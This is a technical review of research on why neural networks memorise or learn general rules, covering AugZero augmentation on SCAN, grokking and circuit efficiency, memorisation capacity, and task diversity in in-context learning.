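The best support for the cost argument comes from a method that Zhou and colleagues call AugZero (augmentation with zero prior knowledge). It copies the vocabulary many times and rewrites the whole data set in each copy, so "walk left and jump" becomes "walk2 left2 and2 jump2". It renames the outputs in the same way. Words from different copies never appear in the same example, so with 200 copies the training data is in effect 200 separate languages with identical grammars.

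Accuracy on Around Right rose from 19.9% to 95.5%, even though the added copies contain no evidence about the missing combination. The original data lacks "around right", the second copy lacks "around2 right2", and so on. A learner that relied only on evidence might even become more confident that the combination is impossible, after finding it missing 200 times.

A natural explanation is that the added patterns make memorisation harder. There are 200 times as many examples to store, and each comes up about 1/200 as often. Relying on the details of any one name also helps a network less when it has to handle 200 different names for "left" and "right". AugZero can't separate the effect of having more examples to store from the effect of seeing each one less often, since it changes both by the same factor, but it removes the main rival explanation for the other results.

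Zhou and colleagues report AugZero results for Around Right and GeoQuery but not for Jump. Jump would have been the harder test because each copy of its data contains one more verb that appears only alone, so the partial rule would fit all 200 copies. On GeoQuery's query split, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 43.6%, a gain of less than one standard error. The evidence that copying alone helps therefore comes from one split of one artificial task.

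### Repeating examples on purpose

Zhou and colleagues tested the repetition hypothesis more directly by changing the order of the training data on GeoQuery. In the first version, the network trained on only 20% of the examples for the first 20% of its training steps. They then gradually added the rest, reaching the full set 80% of the way through training. The second version was the same, except that it began with examples containing only 20% of the place names.

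| Training data | Order | Query split (%) | Question split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 42.4 | 64.5 |
| Original | Repeated examples | 24.8 | 55.5 |
| Original | Repeated names | 1.7 | 43.1 |
| 20 times | Ordinary | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| 20 times | Repeated examples | 45.0 | 68.5 |
| 20 times | Repeated names | 31.4 | 49.1 |

Repeating examples hurt performance badly with the original data and hardly at all with the augmented data. This makes sense because a fifth of the augmented set is still four times the size of the whole original set. Repeating names hurt most at both sizes, even though the augmented subset contained many different sentences. A long period of training on few different words seems to do the most harm.

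The experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the model trains less on examples added late and each training step changes the weights less by then. In Zhou and colleagues' schedule, the learning rate peaks at step 5,000 and falls to about 35% of its peak by step 40,000, when the last examples are added. Some of the lost accuracy may come from learning the late examples badly rather than from memorising the early ones too well.

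Evidence from other tasks suggests that the harm from repetition depends on how often examples repeat. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained Transformers to multiply two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Each training run used 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of different examples varied. Networks trained on each example about once stayed at chance, around 3%. Average accuracy was 5% with 100 million different examples, 60% with 50 million (about 12 repeats each) and 40% with 25 million. With 10 million or fewer, the networks overfitted and accuracy fell below 5%.

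If less repetition always pushed networks towards the rule, the networks that saw fresh examples throughout would have done best, but they didn't. The second hypothesis therefore can't hold for every task and every amount of data. The result doesn't contradict Zhou's findings on SCAN, because the test did not hold back any particular kind of combination.

Zhou and colleagues cited a 2022 study by Hernandez and others, in which repeating a small part of the training data harmed language models. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) confirms the harm but finds it greatest at intermediate levels of repetition. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million weights, and repeated documents always made up 10% of the training text. For the largest model, repeating each of these documents about 155 times did the most damage, reducing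 performance as much as cutting the computing budget by a third. Repeating a larger collection fewer times or a smaller one more times did less damage. The researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, so the result bears only indirectly on compositional rules.

### Longer sentences and harder examples

The augmentations described so far add words. Zhou and colleagues built SCAN* to vary sentence length as well. It is a version of SCAN with 200 primitives and no limit on how many phrases "and" and "after" can join. They trained networks on commands of up to L words and tested them on commands of L to 2L words. Accuracy rose from about 15% when L was 62 to over 80% when L was 250.

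Longer sentences are harder to memorise, so this fits the argument that models move toward compositional solutions when memorisation becomes harder. But each training step always uses 128 examples, so longer sentences also give the network more practice per step. Training on sentences of one to 250 words may also make the network more likely to treat length as irrelevant than training on sentences of at most 62 words.

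The effect reversed when Zhou and colleagues used long sentences to teach a new verb. On a Jump test in SCAN*, cutting the maximum length of the training examples from 500 words to 62 raised accuracy from 16.7% to 47.3%. Limiting each example to two different primitives, while keeping the total vocabulary the same, gave an accuracy of 49.1%.

This is a problem for any version of the argument that considers only how much storage memorising requires. Long examples with many primitives take more storage than short ones, so they should have pushed the network harder towards the rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the correct composition is easier to work out from simple examples. There are few ways to misread "twice" in "walk twice", but in a command with dozens of joined phrases, the network has to work out which part of the output belongs to which word. Adding complexity can therefore make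 both memorising and learning the rule harder, and variety across examples seems to be more useful than complexity within each one.

Results on natural language were less clear. Zhou and colleagues used ATIS (flight queries), SMCalFlow (requests to a digital assistant) and SMCalFlow-CS (a version of SMCalFlow that tests new combinations of requests). They scored an example as harder the less it resembled others in the data. They then trained networks on the easiest quarter, the hardest quarter, or an equal mix of the two, keeping the number of examples the same.

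| Data set | Easiest (%) | Hardest (%) | Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 40.9 | 52.3 | 48.1 |
| SMCalFlow | 37.4 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS | 36.7 | 38.4 | 39.4 |

On the two ordinary data sets, SMCalFlow and ATIS, the hardest examples were clearly better than the easiest, probably because unusual examples cover more of what people say. On SMCalFlow-CS the mixture scored highest, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that simple examples still help with composition. But it beat the hardest examples by only one point, with three runs per condition and a standard deviation of about one point in each, so the difference may well be due to chance. There is firmer evidence in how much less the score fell on SMCalFlow-CS when only easy examples were used. It fell by 1.7 points, compared with 9.0 on SMCalFlow and 11.4 on ATIS.

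## Do networks pay more to memorise more data while the rule costs the same?

The answer seems to be yes for one small arithmetic task. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the weights each solution needed. Their memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. Later work qualifies this. The rule does need somewhat larger weights when a task gains new symbols, and weight size can't be the only thing that moves a network from memorising to the rule.

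### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues wanted to explain grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They use "circuit" to mean any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into answers. They suppose that one network can contain two circuits that both fit the training data, one that stores the examples and another that follows the rule.

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The network is more confident in the correct answer when that answer's logit is further above the others. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

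Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α is the strength of the weight decay. Once a circuit gets every training example right, the prediction loss can still fall if the answers become more confident, but that usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term. The balance between the two terms favours the more efficient circuit. Suppose the rule reaches a certain confidence with a norm of 5, and stored answers need a norm of 10. The penalties are 12.5α and 50α, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the store, even though every training answer stays the same.

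Explaining the delay in grokking also requires assuming that the network learns the store of memorised examples faster than the rule. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. The simulation reproduced grokking when the rule needed half the norm of the store but was slower to learn. The test loss never fell when the rule needed twice the norm, and it fell at once when the two were equally quick to learn.

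*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an even smaller example. A model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this perfectly. From starting weights of −1 and 1, training first moves to roughly 0 and 2, which would give 2 as the answer to 3 + 1. Weight decay then slowly shifts the weights to about 1 and 1, which is ordinary addition and has the smallest sum of squares of the pairs that fit. Weight decay helps only when the correct rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives. If the correct rule here had been "double the second number", weight decay would have moved the model away from it.

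### Adding one more example

To explain why the rule should be more efficient, Varma and colleagues consider what happens when a network has already fitted its training set and the set gains one more example.

- If the network already gets the new example right, its weights can stay as they are, and so can its efficiency.
- If the network gets the new example wrong, its weights have to change to fit it. The network then normally needs a larger norm for the same confidence.

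A general solution already fits any new training example, whereas a memorising one nearly always has to store it separately. As the training set grows, the rule's efficiency should therefore stay constant while the efficiency of memorisation falls.

This is Zhou and colleagues' argument, but with solutions compared by weight size. The partial rule for "jump" is a problem here too, since new commands with "walk" or "run" shouldn't make that rule less efficient either. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the two extremes. This assumption is more reasonable for arithmetic than for language.

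### The test on modular addition

Their main task was addition modulo 113. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained single-layer Transformers on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on others. The test pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers, but the training set has no systematic gap like the one in SCAN's Jump split.

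Earlier work by Nanda and others had identified the rule that networks learn for this task. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles and finds the answer that matches the total. For inputs a and b, the logit for a candidate answer c is

logit(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over a few whole numbers k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct, and for a wrong answer at least some are very likely to be well below 1. The same formula covers all 12,769 pairs, so it needs no change when the training set grows.

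Varma and colleagues studied memorisation and the rule in separate networks. One group trained on random labels, which it could only memorise. The other trained on large sets with the true labels, and the researchers checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the cosine pattern. They varied the number of examples, the strength of weight decay and the random seed, which sets the starting weights, then compared the weight norms of networks with similar logits. The norm rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the networks that had learned the rule.

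Individual seeds varied a lot around the averages, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some networks that used the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that many different circuits can carry out the same method, and that the starting weights determine which one the network learns.

Random labels may also overstate how hard it is to memorise real sums. A network that stores true sums can use one entry for both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, which isn't possible when the two have unrelated labels. The test also added examples while keeping the same 113 numbers, so it supports the claim that more examples make memorising harder, but doesn't show what happens when the data gains new primitives.

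### The critical dataset size

If memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows and the rule does not, the two should be equally efficient at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Below it, weight decay should favour memorising even in a network that could learn the rule. Their theory also implies that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the critical size, because it doesn't change which of the two is more efficient.

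They used this to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on less data. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was perfect, then continued with only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect. The drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Nine other arithmetic and symbolic tasks also showed ungrokking, and in most of them the drop again did not depend on weight decay strength.

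This is probably the best evidence for the theory. The second stage contained no new examples to interfere with the old ones, and the rule already fitted everything in it. A theory based only on how hard the rule is to find would not explain why the network lost it. Patel's Transformer similarly lost a working rule for "jump" after further training on the original SCAN data. But with over 13,000 commands to store, a pure lookup table is unlikely to have needed fewer resources than the rule.

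The second prediction, "semi-grokking", was less firm because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. Near the critical size, training might produce a mixture of the two circuits, and test accuracy would then rise late but only part of the way. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples spent about ten million epochs at roughly 55% accuracy and then reached 100%.

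Six out of 200 is a low rate, but the effect is hard to observe because the critical dataset size varies with the seed. A bigger problem for the theory is that this size also depends on where training starts. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples could end up at around 70% accuracy, while networks that started with the rule reached the same level with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

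The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, can also matter. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that networks trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 127 learned the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. Near the boundary, both solutions can be stable, and the details of training determine which one the network reaches.

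### Does efficiency explain grokking?

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, although it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, may have a similar effect to weight decay.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm was rising, a clear counterexample to the view that grokking requires the norm to fall. In their account, a network first fits the data using its initial features and only later learns features that suit the task. They could lengthen or remove the delay before generalisation by changing a factor that multiplies the network's output.

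Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also found grokking with rising norms and no weight decay. They trained a student network to match the outputs of a teacher that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The student generalised from 20% of the pairs, below the 25% they give as the critical dataset size for grokking. Ordinary training on 20% had failed even after 30,000 iterations.

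That is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The teacher's outputs contain information that the answers alone lack, so the student was not learning from the same data. The 25% threshold, about 2,900 examples, may also depend on the length of training. Varma's network generalised fully from 1,532 examples, but only after about 18 million epochs.

Other results support a role for weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared different rules for updating the weights. Networks trained with standard backpropagation grokked on modular addition. Networks trained with some other rules fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The two groups kept different amounts of weight in directions that didn't affect the training outputs, with no overlap across nine set-ups and three seeds each. This fits the idea that weight decay has to remove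 weight that the training data doesn't require, and that some update rules keep adding it back.

It is less clear whether the norm has to fall to a particular level. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that six network designs all grokked when their norms had almost finished falling, and took this as support for a threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the idea by holding the norm fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at every level the researchers chose, but the time they took rose exponentially with the norm. This result is compatible with circuit efficiency, since at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still gives more confident answers and a lower loss.

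It is also unclear whether a small norm helps a network find the rule or finding the rule allows the norm to shrink. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this problem and argues that the size of each update relative to the weights is what matters. Truong's intervention changes that ratio as well as the norm. But in Truong's experiments, changing the norm altered the time to grokking about nineteenfold, while changing the learning rate altered it only about twofold, so relative update size is probably not the full explanation.

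Efficiency seems to be one cause of grokking when weight decay is present, and other causes can produce it too. The most important measurement for this section, that memorising more data takes larger weights, would hold even if the explanation of grokking were wrong. But without weight decay, nothing in the training loss directly penalises large weights, so the need for larger weights would have to influence training in some other way.

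### How fast does the cost of memorising grow?

Varma and colleagues showed that the weight norm needed for memorising rises with the amount of data, but did not give a formula for it. Other researchers have measured a related quantity, the number of weights a network needs to store a given amount of random data.

Estimates of how much a network can memorise range from about 0.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit for random binary sequences. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.785 bits in small Transformers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives 2 bits for language models that saw each fact 1,000 times. Morris and others found the highest value, about 3.6 bits, by training GPT-style models on random sequences. The tasks and training methods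 differ, but if the number of bits per weight is constant, storing twice as much unrelated information takes twice as many weights, which is close to the proportionality that Zhou and colleagues assumed.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, seem at first to contradict this. They created random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and looked for the smallest one-layer Transformer that could memorise all of them. The width it needed, meaning the length of the vector for each symbol, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

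width ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A width of about 20 was enough for 49,920 facts. The main body of that network had 4,617 weights, or about one for every eleven facts. The number of weights per fact fell steadily as the data set grew.

These figures leave out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every symbol. In these data sets the number of symbols grew with the number of facts, so the table grew too. At the largest size it made up 99% of all the weights. When Basareh and colleagues counted every weight, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight from 1,560 facts upwards. By that count, the number of weights needed per fact rises a little, from about 4 with 1,560 facts to between 6 and 7 with 49,920, because each answer is one object from a longer list.

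A further experiment supports the view that the embedding table stored much of the information. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much smaller. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all weights, the networks stored about 2.2 bits per weight in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Overall, the October 2026 results agree fairly well with the earlier estimates. The number of weights needed per fact falls only if the embedding table is left out of the count.

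Basareh and colleagues also tested data with some structure. In one version, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of". In another, one relation combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upwards, the structured sets needed smaller networks than random sets of the same size, but only when the researchers tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. When they tuned only the last two, training did not find these smaller solutions, and the structured sets needed networks as large as the random sets did.

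The training time a network needs to memorise an example can fall as it memorises more. Nguyen and colleagues trained Transformers on random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced the whole set with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network could memorise some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The networks had learned general ways of telling sequences apart, which made any new sequence easier to store. This complicates the second hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, because a larger training set repeats each example less often but also gives the network more practice at memorising.

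A network with plenty of spare weights can memorise its training data without running out of room. Kim and Linzen's networks had around 10 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could store about 800 bits for each training example in COGS, which is probably more than most of the logical forms need. If harder memorising pushed networks like these towards a rule, it was more likely because it required larger weights or longer training than because they ran out of space.

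### What does the rule cost when the task grows?

The claim that the rule's cost stays constant holds up well when the data gains examples and less well when it gains symbols. Truong and colleagues measured both for modular addition. With a modulus of 59, they increased the share of pairs used in training from 30% to 65%. The weight norm at the moment of grokking hardly changed, staying between 54.8 and 56.4. Raising the modulus, which adds new numbers to the task, did increase it:

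| Modulus | Possible pairs | Weight norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 841 | 42 |
| 41 | 1,681 | 48 |
| 59 | 3,481 | 55 |
| 79 | 6,241 | 61 |
| 97 | 9,409 | 67 |

From the first row to the last, the number of pairs rises elevenfold, while the squared norm, which weight decay penalises, rises about 2.5-fold. The norm at grokking is an imperfect measure of the norm the rule needs, since the network may still contain some stored answers and the norm also depends on the strength of weight decay. Still, the pattern resembles the worked example in bits, where a new verb added few bits to the rule and many to the lookup table.

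In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same task, addition modulo q, in a network with one hidden layer. They proved an upper limit on the norm the network needs to compute the whole addition table with a fixed margin of confidence. The limit is the same whichever pairs are in the training set. It implies that the required norm grows no faster than about the cube root of q, apart from a logarithmic factor. Truong's measured norms grew as q to the power 0.38, which is close to the cube root, although Truong used different networks and the measured norms were not the smallest possible.

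Gu and colleagues then proved that when q is large, solutions that fit the training pairs but get a fixed share of the others wrong can't have a norm this small. For any fixed share of pairs in training, the chance that every smallest-norm solution gets nearly all the remaining pairs right approaches 100% as q grows. This is the strongest form of the argument that the rule needs a smaller norm than memorisation, but real training may not reach a smallest-norm solution.

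The result depends on the task having a rule. Gu and colleagues also proved that no learning method can reliably fill in the missing entries of a large random Latin square, a table in which each symbol appears once in every row and column but which otherwise follows no pattern. In their experiments with a modulus of 97, networks generalised in all 30 runs when the task was addition with the numbers renamed at random. In 24 runs on tables built from random matchings, the networks fitted the training pairs but ended with less than 0.14% of the other pairs right.

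In *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied tasks closer to the compositional case. Each task combines a few modules, each of which is a set of weights for a small network. The learner receives an input and a description of the active modules, and has to produce the combined network's output. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a standard network can perform the whole family of tasks to a given precision with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons that is enough, while the number of three-module combinations to memorise rises almost ninefold, from 560 to 4,960.

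The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training finds it. Its bound is on the number of neurons rather than the size of the weights, and halving the permitted error quadruples that bound. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, networks did generalise to new combinations when the training tasks covered the modules well enough. With enough data, larger networks did better than smaller ones despite having more room to memorise, which is hard to explain by a shortage of storage space. The researchers take this result as evidence of a general tendency towards simple solutions.

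## Why would training choose the simpler solution when memorising fits the data better?

Training seems to trade off how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is, and fit counts for more as training continues. A model can therefore learn a simple general solution early and switch to memorising later, and more diverse data delays that switch. Most of the evidence comes from small Transformers trained on statistical tasks.

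On SCAN, a lookup table and the full rule can both fit the training data perfectly, so even a slight bias toward the rule could be enough for a model to learn it. Experiments on in-context learning are more puzzling, because memorising gives a lower training loss than the general solution in those experiments. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Researchers often study it by training a network on a fixed set of tasks and testing it on new ones.

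### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on regression problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y was the weighted sum w·x plus noise, and had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The researchers varied the task diversity, which is the number of different tasks in training. Every training sequence had new values of x and new noise.

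They compared the networks with two ideal methods:

- The memorising method stores every training task. It checks how well each stored w explains the pairs in the prompt, then averages the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit well.
- The general method is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate w from the pairs alone while keeping the estimate small. It uses no knowledge of the training tasks.

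Memorising gives the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks because it uses the fact that w is one of a limited set. But it does badly on a new w unless a stored one is close.

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising method. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. Training on more sequences per task moved the network towards memorising below a threshold of somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. In the standard run with 32,768 tasks, the network trained on each task about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of chances to learn them.

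The network may still have been memorising, but too imprecisely to tell the stored tasks apart. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the memorising method, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the blurred version.

The threshold depends on the network and the task. A smaller Transformer reached it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training that network four times as long did not change the threshold. Doubling the length of w roughly doubled it. Stronger weight decay lowered it, as circuit efficiency would suggest, but also made the predictions worse.

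Simpler models show a similar effect. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training prompts at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192. The gap between performance on old and new tasks narrowed, both in a model that learned its own features and in one with fixed features. With fixed features, some of the improvement on new tasks came with worse performance on old ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) worked out exactly how a one-layer linear model trains. The model's error on new tasks rose during training when task diversity was low and fell steadily when diversity was high. Each training example in that model has its own task, so the result can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the amount of data.

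### Two ways to guess the next ball

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when a network would memorise and when it would generalise. They used a regression task, an urn task and a classification task. In the urn task, the network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the type of the next ball. In the classification task, it sees noisy items with labels, then labels a noisy copy of one of them.

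The urn task is the easiest to work through by hand. A memorising predictor stores the proportions in all D training urns and works out which urn the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor only counts the balls:

estimated share of a type = (number seen + 1) / (balls drawn + number of types)

Suppose each ball is either red or blue, and training used only urn A (50% red) and urn B (10% red).

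| Balls seen | True share of red | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reds in 2 draws, from urn A | 50% | 48% | 75% |
| 9 reds in 10 draws, from a new urn | 90% | 50% | 83% |

After two balls, the memorising predictor is nearly right about urn A, while the small sample misleads the generalising one. With the new urn, the memorising predictor's estimate can never go above 50%, however many red balls it sees.

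### The trade-off in a formula

Wurgaft and colleagues treated the two predictors as rival hypotheses, and training as the gradual collection of evidence about which is better. They made two assumptions:

- Learning slows down. The loss falls as a power law, A/N^α above its final value, where N is the number of training steps and A and α are constants. A network therefore gains less evidence from each step than an ideal learner would. Adding up the gains gives an effective amount of evidence proportional to N^(1−α).
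- Training has a simplicity bias. Before any evidence, the probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β). K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the predictor, and β sets how strongly training penalises length.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of two hypotheses are the evidence for one over the other plus the log of their starting odds. This gives

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

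The remaining symbols are:

- D is the task diversity.
- ΔL(D) is how much lower the average loss of the memorising predictor is on the training tasks.
- γ is a constant that converts training steps into evidence.
- ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for the difference in complexity. It stands for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the program lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors.

The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors. They have equal weight when the log odds are 0. The memorising predictor has 88% of the weight when the log odds are 2 and 12% when they are −2.

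The shortest program can't be computed in general, so the researchers used compressed file sizes instead. They wrote each predictor as a short computer program, added any table of tasks it needed, compressed the result with four standard compression programs, and took the size of the smallest file.

More diversity makes the complexity term larger, because the memorising program has to include every urn, while the counting program stays the same. Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about training examples rather than tasks. Diversity also shrinks ΔL, an effect their argument leaves out. As the number of urns grows, the stored urns cover the possible proportions more densely, so the two predictors give more similar answers and memorising brings less benefit.

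To see how the two effects combine, take invented values of 0.5 for α and 1 for γ, and suppose the complexity term grows with the square root of the number of urns. The odds are then even when N = (complexity term / loss advantage)².

| Urns (D) | Complexity term | Loss advantage of memorising | Steps until odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 128 | 14.1 | 0.08 | about 31,000 |
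| 256 | 20 | 0.06 | about 111,000 |

In this example, the time grows faster than diversity because the loss advantage of memorising also shrinks. If that advantage had stayed at 0.10, the time would only have doubled with each doubling of the urns.

### How well does the formula fit?

Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks for each of 72 versions of a task, with 4 to 4,096 different tasks in the mixture. For each version, they fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of diversity and training time, and checked the formula on the rest.

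The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 for classification. Its estimate of how far each network had moved from generalising to memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with the measured position in all three tasks.

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β, the penalty for complexity was much too steep. This suggests that the penalty grows more slowly than the length of the table, whereas Zhou and colleagues assumed that memorising gets harder in proportion to the complexity of the examples.

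The good fit is stronger evidence for the overall pattern than for the explanation behind it. File size is a crude measure of what is difficult for a Transformer. In three versions of the classification task, the two programs compressed to about the same size when there were few items, although the networks clearly tended to memorise. The researchers had to multiply the size of the general program by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and left out the start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.

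The formula also assumes a simplicity bias without explaining its source. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that networks learned simpler mappings more quickly on a compositional task, so training may favour simpler solutions partly because networks learn them faster.

### Generalisation can be temporary

At the start of training, there is little evidence, so the complexity term dominates and the formula favours the generalising predictor. Evidence then accumulates for the memorising predictor because it has the lower loss. At moderate diversity, a network should therefore generalise first and memorise later. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this order, the reverse of grokking, in all three tasks. The networks of Marty and colleagues made a similar switch, from relying on digit shapes to relying on watermarks, as their training data grew.

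In the urn task, the time until the network lost its general solution grew faster than linearly with diversity, as the formula predicted. The researchers trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but allowed 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. At the two highest diversities, the switch deviated from the prediction because the networks' progress towards memorising slowed. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors. Gradually lowering the rate could bring them closer to full memorisation, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

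Raventós and colleagues measured a different point in training, the step at which a network came closest to ridge regression. In their small Transformer, the number of steps needed to reach this point grew only as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, up to 1,024 tasks. The two results are compatible because a network can start to move away from the general solution long before it is halfway to memorising.

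### Wider networks memorise more

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the layer that processes each position in the sequence, from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks memorised more at the same diversity and training time. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty on complexity seemed to be weaker in wider networks.

Similarly, adding layers or lengthening the internal vectors raised the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' small Transformer. Longer vectors made no difference in their larger network, so the effect of size may level off. Zhou and colleagues' deeper network also needed more added verbs.

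Redhardt and colleagues, however, found that larger networks did better on new combinations when there was enough data. The results may differ because of how well each solution fits. In the urn task, the memorising predictor always has a lower loss, so a weaker complexity penalty helps it. When the rule fits the training data just as well, extra capacity gives memorising less of an advantage.

### Does the general solution last above the threshold?

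Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks got closer to ridge regression throughout training but approached the memorising predictor faster. They argue that these networks would also eventually switch to memorising, though it might take extremely long.

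The measurements are compatible because a network can get closer to both predictors at once as its errors shrink. The disagreement is about what would happen after much longer training. The formula implies that the network should always end up memorising if doing so gives even slightly lower loss.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give a reason why training might not choose the simpler solution. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorised first because the mechanism for memorising formed before the one for the best general solution. Between the two, it generalised for a while and then memorised. Above the upper one, they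 believe the network keeps the general solution indefinitely, because it can't reliably represent and retrieve so many chains.

The estimate of the upper threshold comes from how long generalisation lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the upper threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes generalisation last about four times as long. The evidence is indirect because no experiment can run forever, but a limit on what the network can represent is plausible.

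Such a limit probably doesn't come from a shortage of storage space. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a two-layer network with 2.65 million weights stayed with ridge regression when trained on 362 or more tasks. Those 362 tasks contain only 2,896 numbers. At the 2 bits per weight found in other memorisation experiments, the network would have room for about 1,800 bits per number. But using the stored tasks is harder than storing them, because the network also has to compare each prompt with every stored task.

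### Other explanations of the trade-off

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar trade-off with a different measure of complexity. Their local learning coefficient is roughly the number of weights that a solution really depends on. They estimated it by making small changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rose. In the theory they used, a solution with loss ℓ and coefficient λ has a total cost after n examples of about

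nℓ + λ log n

As the number of examples increases, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so with enough examples a complex solution with a lower loss has the lower sum of the two terms. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 50, it has the lower sum after about 54,500 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.005 and raises λ by 100, this takes about 248,000 examples.

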